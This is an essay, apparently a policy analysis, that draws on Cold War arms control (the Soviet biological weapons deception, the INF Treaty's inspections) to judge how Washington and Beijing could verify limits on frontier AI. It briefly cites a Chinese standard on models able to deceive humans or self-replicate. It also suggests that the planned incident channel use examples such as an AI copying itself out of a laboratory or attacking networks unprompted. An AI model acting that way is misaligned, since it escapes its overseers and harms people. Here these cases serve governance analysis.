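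Some in Moscow may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Zilinskas suspects that the agency's senior officers knew better, but the FBI and the US Army had given them reason to be unsure. The two had been feeding Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research since 1965, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret offensive programme continued. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether the deception had backfired.

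Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the messages did not affect the decision to violate the convention. He also notes that the messages do not appear in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, and that Soviet intelligence never found where the supposed American programme was. This evidence is good for the later years but weaker for 1971, because few people took part in the decision and the papers begin fifteen years after it. The messages were probably not the main cause, since the scientists and Smirnov had their own reasons for wanting the programme, but they would have made it harder for anyone in Moscow to argue that Nixon was sincere.

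The diplomats who accepted the ban may not have known what the generals were planning, since only a few people even within the General Staff knew of the existing programme. Some officials certainly knew by 1990, when the United States and Britain challenged Moscow about it. According to CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, a deputy foreign minister told the scientist who delivered the official denial that "none of what is written here is true". Gorbachev also knew of the programme but repeatedly denied it to George Bush and Margaret Thatcher. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

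### The zero option

In the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed new medium-range nuclear missiles, the SS-20s, that could hit Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to base 572 American missiles there in response, and to negotiate in the meantime. On 18 November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if Moscow withdrew all its own, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option*. Moscow would have had to remove about 1,100 missiles in return for a promise not to deploy missiles the Americans had not yet built.

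Many people thought Reagan's aides had designed the zero option to fail. In ADST's oral history *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), one American diplomat recalled that it was seen as an attempt to sabotage the talks. Thomas Graham, a senior arms control official at the time, told Boston Review that the administration wanted the negotiations to fail so the deployments could go ahead. Other officials denied this, though all of them connected the proposal with the anti-nuclear protests in Europe. Perle, who devised it, remembered having trouble persuading his superior, Weinberger, who feared Moscow would accept.

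Reagan probably meant the zero option sincerely. Granieri argues in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect* that Reagan saw even the arms build-up as a way to get rid of nuclear weapons. His secretary of state, Alexander Haig, thought zero could never be a basis for negotiation and wanted to ask for "the lowest possible number" instead. Thatcher later wrote that she had gone along with the zero option hoping the Soviets would never agree. According to *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision*, NATO governments were convinced they needed the new missiles but lacked the political will to rule out trading all of them away.

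At first the talks went as they had hoped. In 1982 the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods, but both governments rejected it. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in late 1983, when the first American missiles arrived in Europe.

### Moscow says yes

Gorbachev accepted most of the zero option at Reykjavik in 1986 as part of a larger package, and in February 1987 he dropped the link to missile defence. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, write that a memo from Yakovlev persuaded him. Yakovlev argued that the Republican right was strong and an election was approaching, so a separate missile treaty had to come soon if Gorbachev wanted a larger treaty while Reagan was still in office. Gorbachev also told the Politburo that dropping the link would respond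 to world public opinion.

Gorbachev also feared the American missiles. The Pershing II, a ballistic missile based in West Germany, could reach Soviet targets within about fifteen minutes, and he compared it to a gun pressed to the temple. In 1981 the United States had asked Moscow to give up missiles it had already deployed in exchange for a promise not to deploy American ones. By 1987 the American missiles were in place, so the same terms would remove them.

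Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

### What the critics argued

Henry Kissinger made the most serious case against the treaty. He doubted that inspectors could reliably detect cheating, and he feared that without the missiles Central Europe would be at the mercy of the larger Soviet conventional forces. He and Richard Nixon wrote an essay for the conservative magazine National Review, in an issue whose cover read "Reagan's Suicide Pact". The Washington Times compared the treaty with the Munich agreement, and a conservative group called it appeasement. Robert Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, said he did not trust Gorbachev and accused Reagan of forcing the treaty on the allies. The British and West German governments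 disliked it, and Geiger's *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* describes the dispute it caused in Bonn.

Some of this, particularly Dole's remark about trust, looks like reactive devaluation. But Kissinger's point about conventional forces would have been just as good in 1981, Haig had opposed the zero option from the start, and Thatcher had never liked it. While Moscow refused the proposal, such people didn't have to object in public, so their existing objections came out when it accepted.

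A government that proposes a limit on frontier AI only because it expects a refusal would run the same risk, since it would be offering terms it likes less than no agreement. If Washington made such an offer and Beijing accepted, Washington would have to sign a treaty that many of its officials opposed or admit that it had not meant the offer. By 1987 Haig's successor, Shultz, thought that withdrawing the zero option after defending it for so long would be "political dynamite". The Senate approved the missile treaty by 93 votes to 5.

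### What the inspectors saw, and what they did not

In March 1987 Soviet negotiators proposed inspections at any time and in any place, although critics had assumed that Moscow would resist inspection. The proposal went further than Washington was willing to accept on its own territory. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the INF Treaty became the first US–Soviet arms agreement to include on-site inspections. Roland Lajoie led the Americans to the first destruction of a Soviet missile in 1988, at the Kapustin Yar test site, which had been closed to foreigners for decades. He reported in *The INF Treaty* that his team had complete access to the missiles and could measure them.

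| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate range | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter range | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The two countries had destroyed all 2,692 missiles by June 1991, including more than two Soviet missiles for each American one.

Moscow was not fully candid about its most disputed concession, the new Oka missile. The Soviet military had tested the Oka only to 400 kilometres, so it seemed to fall outside the treaty. Gorbachev agreed to include it after Shultz pressed him, and kept his top military adviser out of the room while he did so. The defence minister called the decision a "state crime". Savranskaya and Blanton found, however, that Soviet experts knew a modified Oka could fly up to 600 kilometres. In October 1987 a paper for a meeting of senior officials advised against telling the Americans. The treaty would have covered a missile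 with that range anyway, so the concession looked more generous to Washington than it was. The Soviet military still had to destroy 239 Okas.

The treaty lasted 32 years. Inspections ended in 2001, and in 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of developing a new medium-range missile in violation of the treaty. The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left in August (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker 2021, *The INF Treaty of 1987*). NATO's secretary general said a Russian violation was the most plausible assessment. Both Washington and Moscow had also come to resent a treaty that left China free to build the missiles they had given up. A limit on frontier AI signed only by the United States and China could lose its appeal in the same way if a third country came close to AGI.

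### Four tests an observer could have applied

An outsider in 1971 or 1987 could not read Politburo papers, but could ask whether Moscow accepted inspection, whether its change of mind had a believable explanation, whether its conduct matched its promise, and what it would give up under the limit. The same questions apply to Nixon's 1969 decision, which many in Moscow wrongly thought was a trick.

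| | US gives up biological weapons, 1969 | Moscow accepts the ban on them, 1971 | Moscow accepts zero, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A tour for Soviet officials in 1972 | None | Extensive |
| Explanation | The weapons had little use | The same reason seemed to fit | Fear of the Pershings, public opinion, hope of larger cuts |
| Visible conduct | Destroyed its stocks before reporters | No visible destruction | Destroyed 1,846 missiles before inspectors |
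| Apparent cost | Low | Low | High |
| Was suspicion justified? | No | Yes | No |

Explanation is the weakest of the tests. In 1971 the innocent explanation for the Soviet reversal, that the Soviets thought biological weapons useless, was plausible and true of some officers, but not of the people who made the decision. In 1987 part of the true explanation was hidden. Studies by the Soviet General Staff had concluded that Soviet armies could not win a war on a nuclear battlefield, but the Communist Party's doctrine of inevitable victory kept that conclusion out of official policy.

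Washington thought biological weapons nearly worthless, so it could learn almost nothing from Moscow's willingness to give them up, as in the earlier example of quick acceptance. The missile treaty seemed to require a large sacrifice from the Soviet Union, which made its acceptance more informative. But a limit is a sacrifice only for a government that obeys it. If Moscow had been able to hide a thousand SS-20s, Washington could have learned nothing from the lopsided reductions.

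Conduct that matches a state's words is much better evidence, but most of it comes after the signature. Seven years after the Soviet Union signed, an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk spread anthrax over part of the city. A decade later, a senior scientist defected and described the programme. The Soviet Union apparently did not begin to destroy its stocks until late 1989.

A state's conduct in one field is also a poor guide to its conduct in another. Gorbachev was concealing the biological programme from the Americans while opening his missile bases to them. The Politburo had begun discussing the programme in November 1986, when it considered a proposal to destroy the stocks but keep everything else. An American who knew this in 1987 could reasonably but wrongly have expected the Soviets to cheat on the missile treaty too.

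Of the four tests, inspection best distinguishes the two Soviet cases, but nobody applied it in 1971. The United States joined the Soviet Union in dropping inspection from the draft treaty, so it never learned how the Soviets would have responded to a firm demand.

In the earlier example, A believed that 40 per cent of rivals in B's position would evade a limit. Suppose A demands intrusive inspection, which 60 per cent of honest rivals would accept but only 10 per cent of evaders would. Out of 100 rivals, 36 honest ones and 4 evaders would accept. If B accepts, A's estimate of the chance that B will evade therefore falls from 40 to 10 per cent, below the 15 per cent at which A could justify signing even if the inspectors never caught anybody.

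Honest sceptics about AGI have their own reason to object to inspectors. If only 30 per cent of them would accept, 18 honest rivals and 4 evaders would say yes, so the chance that a rival who accepts is evading would be 18 per cent. After a refusal the chance would be 46 per cent, hardly more than the 40 per cent A believed at the start. Refusing inspectors would therefore be weaker evidence of evasion by a government that is known to doubt AGI.

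Inspection did not settle Moscow's doubts about Nixon. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials who wanted to keep their own programme could accept that the laboratories had closed but claim that the work had moved to universities and private companies. This was false, but touring the closed laboratories could not disprove it. Governments trying to prove that they have stopped frontier AI development will face stronger suspicion of this kind, because private companies already do most of the work.

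### The biological weapons case in the AI debate

The week before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in 2026, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, cited the Soviet biological weapons programme to argue against any binding AI agreement with China. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking about shared risks and crisis channels instead. It argues that the Biological Weapons Convention restricted the countries that kept it, while the Soviet Union used it as cover to build a huge arsenal. R Street expects the same from a binding AI agreement, because cheating is hard to detect and no one can count AI capability the way navies counted tonnage.

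The convention did less harm to the United States than this suggests. Washington had given up biological weapons for its own reasons more than two years before it signed, so the treaty took away nothing it wanted to keep. It is also unclear how much Moscow gained. Its biological weapons could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, according to Leitenberg, though they could have done terrible damage in Europe or China. In an AI treaty, an American government that believed in AGI would be giving up something it valued highly, so undetected cheating would hurt it far more. R Street's warning therefore applies more strongly to AI than to the case it cites.

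But the convention had no inspectors, so its failure is evidence against treaties without inspection. R Street does not discuss the INF Treaty, under which inspectors watched a rival destroy the weapons it had promised to give up. An AI agreement could resemble either treaty, depending on what it limited. Biopreparat could hide among drug factories because the same equipment makes vaccines and weapons, and a data centre can likewise run a search engine or train a forbidden model. But large training runs need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are easier to find than a fermenter, so a limit on those would be closer to the missile treaty. A limit on research into better algorithms would be closer to a ban on biological research, which the superpowers left out of the convention.

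## Chinese statements about AGI and AI risk as evidence of what Beijing wants

Officials in Washington rely heavily on Chinese statements to judge how much Beijing values AGI, because American inspectors do not visit Chinese data centres. China's leaders talk mostly about growth and control, while some of their advisers warn that AI could cause human extinction.

### What leaders have said

In a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), President Xi Jinping called AI "a new engine of world economic growth" and said that laws, monitoring and emergency systems should keep it "always under human control". He also called for measures to "forestall loss of control", in a passage quoted in MIRI's collection of Chinese statements.

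Other senior figures have said similar things. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. That July, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework for governing AI "as soon as possible". In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had warned that AI could become a "runaway wild horse", and wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Xi also compared AI to a horse, but more positively, describing it as a "fine steed" that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

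None of the leaders' statements that MIRI quotes mentions AGI or superintelligence. A leader can worry about losing control of AI without expecting it to match people at most kinds of work.

### What the state has published

In its Five-Year Plan of March 2026, Beijing promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in a forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. An analysis by the consultancy Trivium China, *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document.

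Some readers doubt that the Chinese term in the new plan refers to AGI. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that the same term has appeared in AI plans since 2017 and may only mean general-purpose AI. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that the new plan mentions general-purpose models separately. This is a good argument against the commenter's reading, since the planners did not need two names for the same thing.

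Even so, "explore" commits Beijing to very little. Trivium China suggests the government may doubt that building ever larger models is the only way to AGI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed idea. The forum post's author noted that AGI got less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

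Chinese officials were writing about AI's dangers before ChatGPT was released. The science ministry said in 2021 that AI should always remain under human control, a phrase Xi later repeated. A 2024 standard called for companies to be cautious with any model with the "ability to deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". But *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) shows that the same standard counts content that incites "the subversion of state power" among AI's main security risks.

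### What advisers and founders have said

Several prominent Chinese scientists are as alarmed about AI as their counterparts in California. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, said in Shanghai in July 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said in March 2024 that an AGI or superintelligence "will see humans as humans see ants".

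These quotations do not show how common such fears are, because MIRI collected only encouraging statements, and Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke in The Wire China, the advisers who doubt that AGI is imminent see current methods as a promising step towards it but probably not enough to reach it. An adviser could hold that view and still be as frightened as Yao.

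Company founders say much less. Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, notes in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely gives interviews. Wang Xingxing, who runs the robot maker Unitree, always says he builds humanoid robots because they make money. When Chinese labs discuss AGI, they define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

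Yaqiu Wang thinks the founders have learned to keep quiet. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view for years after criticising financial regulators. More recently, the authorities stopped executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while they investigated its sale to Meta, and later blocked the sale. Founders would have the same reasons to keep quiet whether they expected AGI next year or thought it a fantasy, so their silence is poor evidence of what they expect.

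### The case that Beijing cares more about applications

The simplest reading is that Beijing means what it publishes. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the Five-Year Plan prioritizes spreading practical uses of AI across the economy. Alvin Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the United States is pursuing superintelligence while China is putting AI to work in factories, hospitals and schools.

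China could be pursuing both frontier research and wide adoption. The Jamestown Foundation finds that Chinese policy treats the two as mutually reinforcing. In September 2026 The Wire China reported that two state-of-the-art Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, had shocked people who thought Chinese labs had neglected the frontier. But private companies built those models, and companies can have ambitions that the government does not share. Graylin says that Beijing had little idea what DeepSeek was doing before it became famous in January 2025.

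### The case that Beijing is hiding its ambitions

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that Beijing has a motive to hide an interest in AGI, because the Biden administration reportedly restricted chip sales partly to keep the United States ahead in developing it.

There is also some evidence that Beijing wants AGI. The Jamestown Foundation argues that AGI has "quietly" become central to Chinese strategy, citing an industry ministry meeting in June 2025 and the "AI+" plan that followed in August, which sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's CSET, also lists AGI among the national government's goals.

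But Jamestown's analysts found Beijing's AGI ambition in public policies, which weakens the claim that Beijing is hiding it. The Soviet Union could conceal its biological weapons because few people needed to know about them. Steering a national industry towards AGI means telling thousands of officials, and Five-Year Plans are one of the main ways Beijing communicates with them. Beijing could still easily play down AGI to foreigners. It could also run a smaller secret programme alongside the public one, and no published document could rule that out.

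### How much official alarm proves

Beijing has also warned its own officials about AI, which supports the view that its fear is sincere. The official summary of an April 2025 Politburo study session on AI referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges". Paul Triolo, a China analyst, explains in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* that Xi uses such sessions to tell the bureaucracy what he wants, so the warning was probably not meant only for Washington.

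MIRI also sees the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a promising sign. The association presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. In a Carnegie Endowment study, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) concluded that the experts behind it, including Yao and Zeng, seem truly worried about catastrophe.

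Singer and colleagues were less sure about the government that supports the association. In mid-2025 the association appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website seemed to exist only in English. Safety comes before development in its English name but after it in its Chinese name. They suspect that the government backed it mainly to have a seat in international discussions.

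Official Chinese statements are weak evidence of what Beijing wants, because an insincere government would make most of them too. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Beijing fears losing control of AI. A government with that fear might publicly call for human control of AI 95 per cent of the time, and one that only wanted prestige and foreign technology might do so 80 per cent of the time. Hearing such a call should raise the official's estimate only from 50 to 54 per cent.

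Xi's speech also served other purposes. MIRI quotes his call to keep AI under human control but not his next sentence, which opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Journalists, including Stanciuc (2026) in *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI*, took the speech partly as criticism of American export controls.

Americans may misunderstand even sincere Chinese statements about AI safety. Yaqiu Wang argues that for Beijing, "AI safety" includes ideological control and the security of the regime. An official who sincerely fears losing control of AI could mainly be worried about chatbots that criticise the Communist Party.

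### Geneva, May 2024

The American and Chinese governments held their only AI talks under President Biden in Geneva in May 2024. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, writes that Washington sent leading technical experts, who outlined the most serious shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats, who complained about American export controls on AI chips.

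McGuire concludes that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. He notes that Chinese companies and officials have repeatedly called the chip controls the biggest constraint on their AI development. He also cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who think that Soviet concessions in arms talks, such as Gorbachev's acceptance of the zero option, hastened the Soviet Union's decline.

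McGuire wants Washington to tighten export controls until its lead grows from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, so that China fears American AI enough to accept limits on its own in return for modest limits on the United States. In the worked example, this would increase what B gains from A's restraint and so lower the payment B needs. But the plan could also convince Beijing that a limit would make American dominance permanent. Graylin, who puts the gap at only two or three months, argues that denying China chips speeds up its search for replacements and leaves Washington with less leverage.

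McGuire was well placed to know what happened in Geneva, but he had also worked for the administration whose chip controls the Chinese delegation was attacking. The events he describes also fit other explanations. A government that sincerely feared AI would still have complained about the chip controls, since it could want both chips and safety. The choice of diplomats may only reflect which ministry was in charge of the talks.

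Six months after Geneva, with the chip controls still in force, Xi agreed with Biden that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If Beijing had cared only about chips, it might have refused to agree unless the US let it buy more of them. McGuire calls the agreement sensible but thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military use of AI on which the two governments could agree. Beijing also gave up almost nothing, so the agreement is weak evidence that it would accept limits that required a sacrifice.

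### Many opinions, one negotiating position

The evidence may point in several directions because people in Beijing disagree. The science minister, Yin Hejun, wrote in an essay quoted in *Comprehensive up-to-date resources* that "development is the greatest security", while experts at CnAISDA want governments to agree on red lines. Singer and colleagues describe several groups competing in 2024 to become China's AI safety institute. Company executives who talk about AGI often give personal views because their firms have no single definition of the term, according to *What is AGI* in the newsletter Geopolitechs.

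Yaqiu Wang stresses that none of these people can challenge the state's final decision, and expects Beijing's negotiating position to be more unified than Washington's. Both accounts can be true, since Chinese officials could disagree about AGI and still follow the same instructions in Geneva. A disciplined delegation therefore doesn't show that China's leaders have made up their minds, and the word "explore" in the Five-Year Plan suggests that they have not.

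### What Beijing has done

Each reading predicts different conduct:

| If Beijing… | Spending and computing | State projects and domestic rules | Delegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| cares mainly about applications | Subsidies for adoption, modest training runs | No AGI project; rules about consumer products | Trade and industry officials |
| hides its AGI ambitions | Large sums under other names; chips concentrated in a few labs | A secret project; few limits on research | Officials who play AGI down |
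| sincerely fears a catastrophe | Money for safety research | Compulsory testing of frontier models | Scientists |
| uses safety talks to get chips | Purchases of every chip on offer | Few rules that slow the labs | Officials who raise export controls |
| has no single view | Ministries and provinces funding different things | Overlapping projects, uneven rules | A different mix each time |

Chinese spending best fits the view that Beijing wants AI applications rather than AGI. Graylin reports that American technology companies have committed more than $800 billion a year to AI for 2025 to 2027 and that China is building a fraction as much. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign in 2025 of a major state investment resembling the Manhattan Project. But the Asia Society reports that the Chinese state now owns part of DeepSeek, which is pursuing AGI. This suggests that the government has some interest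 in AGI.

Beijing's handling of chips counts against the simplest version of McGuire's argument. Beijing requires Chinese companies to get approval before buying Nvidia's H200 chip, and Graylin cites remarks by the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that none had been sold. *China Bulletin* (2026), published by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, reports that Chinese leaders have also pressed their labs to use domestic hardware. Chinese leaders may still want American chipmaking equipment, or better chips than the H200.

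Domestic rules give the least support to the view that Beijing sincerely fears an AI catastrophe. China regulates AI heavily, but its 2023 rules on generative AI dealt mainly with politically sensitive content. Singer and colleagues found in 2025 that Beijing's new role in international safety talks had not yet led to rigorous safety testing of frontier models at home. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry, but these commitments are much weaker than compulsory testing.

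The choice of delegates has changed since Geneva. In September 2026 Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a Chinese team to New York for trade talks that also covered AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times's *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Discussing AI alongside tariffs makes it easier to trade concessions on one for concessions on the other, which would suit a government that wanted chips. But Washington sent Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, so the format reflects American choices too.

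In November Bessent said that the US and China would use a further dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That work needs engineers, so if Beijing sends people who test models, their presence will be better evidence of sincere concern than another speech.

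### Unwilling or unable?

A shortage of advanced chips could also explain most of this conduct. A country with few of them will train smaller models, look for efficient methods and earn its money from applications, whether its leaders think AGI is a fantasy or badly want it but cannot get the computing power. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. If both kinds of leaders would act the same way under that shortage, this conduct does not show whether Beijing wants AGI.

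A government's behaviour once the shortage eases is more informative. Suppose a government that expects AGI within a few years and wants to win would restrict imports of a newly available chip only 10 per cent of the time, while any other government would do so 60 per cent of the time. An observer who initially thought the two kinds of government equally likely should, after seeing restrictions, put the chance of the first kind at 14 per cent. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 are therefore some of the best evidence that it is not sprinting towards AGI.

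Beijing's restrictions on buying American chips are better evidence of when it expects AGI than of whether it wants it. Leaders who were indifferent to AGI might build up their own chip industry first, but so would leaders who wanted AGI and expected it in fifteen years, especially if they feared that Washington might cut off sales again.

Observers could also look at how China allocates its chips. A shortage limits the total, but the government can still choose whether its own data centres mostly train frontier models or run services for factories and hospitals.

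Whether a government is unwilling or unable to pursue AGI also affects how much compensation it would require in a deal. A government that cannot pursue AGI gives up little by accepting a frontier limit, however much it wants AGI, so its reservation price is low for now. Compensating it with chips could change that. In the worked example, B valued its AI work at 20 and gained by falsely claiming to value it at 35. If A gave B chips that raised the value of B's AI work to 35, the false claim would become true, and B would have a stronger reason to leave the agreement.

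### Taking the payment and cheating

One commenter in an online forum argued that Beijing would make a terrible partner if it doubted that AI could destroy humanity. The commenter imagined that Washington sincerely believed in this danger, while all of Beijing's experts called it Western craziness. In Beijing's place, the commenter would demand as many concessions as possible, especially over Taiwan, and then break the agreement, preferably in secret. Washington could hardly punish this by restarting research that it thought would kill everyone.

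This is one person's speculation, but it identifies a weakness in the convinced state's position. The more dangerous a government thinks AGI is, the less believable its threat to resume the race. It would need other ways to punish cheating, and those depend on what it conceded to get the agreement. If Washington had lifted tariffs, it could restore them within weeks, but it could not undo a concession over Taiwan.

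The commenter's premise now looks weaker, because Yao and Zeng, two of China's best-known AI scientists, do not think the danger is a Western delusion. Another participant in the discussion doubted that China's leaders would need experts to understand the basic argument that building something more intelligent than people could go badly.

A government thoroughly sceptical of AGI would also have little reason to cheat on an agreement in order to build it. If it cheated, it would be for ordinary benefits, such as better software and weapons. A limit on frontier AI that left most commercial AI alone would remove part of the temptation to cheat.

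## American statements about superintelligence as Beijing hears them

Late on 25 September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China had set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". President Donald Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead, for all AI, including software as ordinary as a spam filter. AI researchers usually use superintelligence to mean AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, a step beyond AGI. An official in Beijing who took the dialogue's name in that sense would have concluded that Washington expected such machines and wanted to talk about them.

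American officials, executives and scientists talk about AGI much more than their Chinese counterparts do, so analysts in Beijing have plenty of statements to study. But these are hard to interpret, because most of the speakers would have reason to say the same things whether or not they believed them.

### Beijing in May

Trump's trip to Beijing in May was the first by an American president since 2017, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, announced a protocol on AI safety in an interview during the summit. The protocol would cover best practices for keeping advanced models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Bessent said Washington could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026).

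Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed that China and the United States would hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. He called them "two leading AI powers" and spoke of promoting AI as well as governing it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Both men had audiences at home. An administration that discusses AI with its main rival has to explain to Americans why this is not a concession, and claiming to be ahead does that. Beijing gains standing when it appears as one of two equals. Neither statement indicates how soon either government expects AGI. Bessent's remark may also have worried Chinese listeners, because the United States might stop talking if it lost its lead.

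Bessent's role was a change from the 2024 Geneva talks. There, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and Washington treated AI as a problem of national security and technology governance, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Beijing treated those talks more like the old climate talks, as one way to support the whole relationship. With the Treasury in charge, Washington has moved towards the Chinese approach. A treasury secretary who is also negotiating tariffs has good reason to keep AI from disrupting those negotiations, so Beijing should expect him to sound calmer about AI than a security official would.

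### One dialogue with two names

Most of the negotiating on AI took place before Xi Jinping reached Washington in September. Berkowitz reports that when Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before, he concentrated on a channel for reporting AI incidents. After the summit, each government published its own account of what the two had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both the White House's September *Fact Sheet* (2026) and the account by the State Council, China's cabinet.

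| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Alerts | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |

The American and Chinese passages nearly match if you replace "SI" with "AI" in the American one. The negotiators seem to have agreed on the substance, and each government then used its own word for the subject. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua, also referred to a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

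The White House said that the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next day the Chinese government described the same dialogue without the term. Xi may have agreed as a courtesy to his host, and his officials may have seen no reason to change their vocabulary. Or the White House may have exaggerated a polite remark. Either way, anyone could compare the claim with the Chinese text within a day, which nobody can do with a claim about what a government expects from AGI.

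The two governments can share a phrase when both want to. In May the White House wrote that they should build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Xi used almost the same words in November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). So Beijing probably chose the term "AI" deliberately, but it could have had several motives. Chinese plans and regulations have used the term for years. Officials may not have wanted to adopt an American president's preferred term, or to sound as if they expected superintelligence. An American analyst who took the Chinese wording as proof that Beijing doubts AGI would make the same mistake as a Chinese analyst who took "super intelligence" as a forecast.

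### What a brand name does to a forecast

Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the American government expects AGI soon. Suppose also that a government with that expectation would name an official dialogue after superintelligence 40 per cent of the time, and any other government 5 per cent of the time. When the analyst sees the name, the estimate should rise to 89 per cent. But if the analyst knows that the president has renamed all AI "superintelligence", the estimate should stay at 50 per cent, because both kinds of government would use the name every time.

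An analyst who missed this could cause both countries to lose a deal. In the worked example, if B overestimated A's belief in AGI by half, it would think A could concede 60 when A's real limit was 40. B might then hold out for 45, and A would refuse.

The new name also leaves Washington without a distinct term that it may need. Suppose an American laboratory built something that surpassed people at almost everything, and the president wanted to warn Xi. The official American term for it would be the same one that already covers chatbots, so Beijing would have better grounds for ignoring the warning than Berlin had for ignoring Russia's in 1914.

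The incident channel has the same weakness. Berkowitz notes that neither government has made clear which incidents would justify using it, or what each would have to tell the other. The term "SI incident" doesn't clarify this, because under Trump's definition it could include a billing error. The two governments could fix this by agreeing on a list of examples, such as an AI system that copies itself out of a laboratory or attacks another country's network without instructions. Such a list would not commit either side to a view of when AGI will arrive.

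### Reluctance about guardrails

The Straits Times reported that in September Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Berkowitz writes that Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race. Trump's reluctance seems more informative than the name of the dialogue, since he was turning down new guardrails.

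An American president's reluctance to accept AI guardrails is hard for Beijing to interpret. A president who thought AGI was near and that America would win would resist them. So would one who saw AI as a large industry and disliked regulation, or one who wanted Beijing to offer more before he agreed. The reluctance is probably most useful as evidence of how much he fears AI, because a president who seriously feared losing control of an AI system would find it awkward to refuse safeguards, though he might do so for a while to hide how badly he wanted them.

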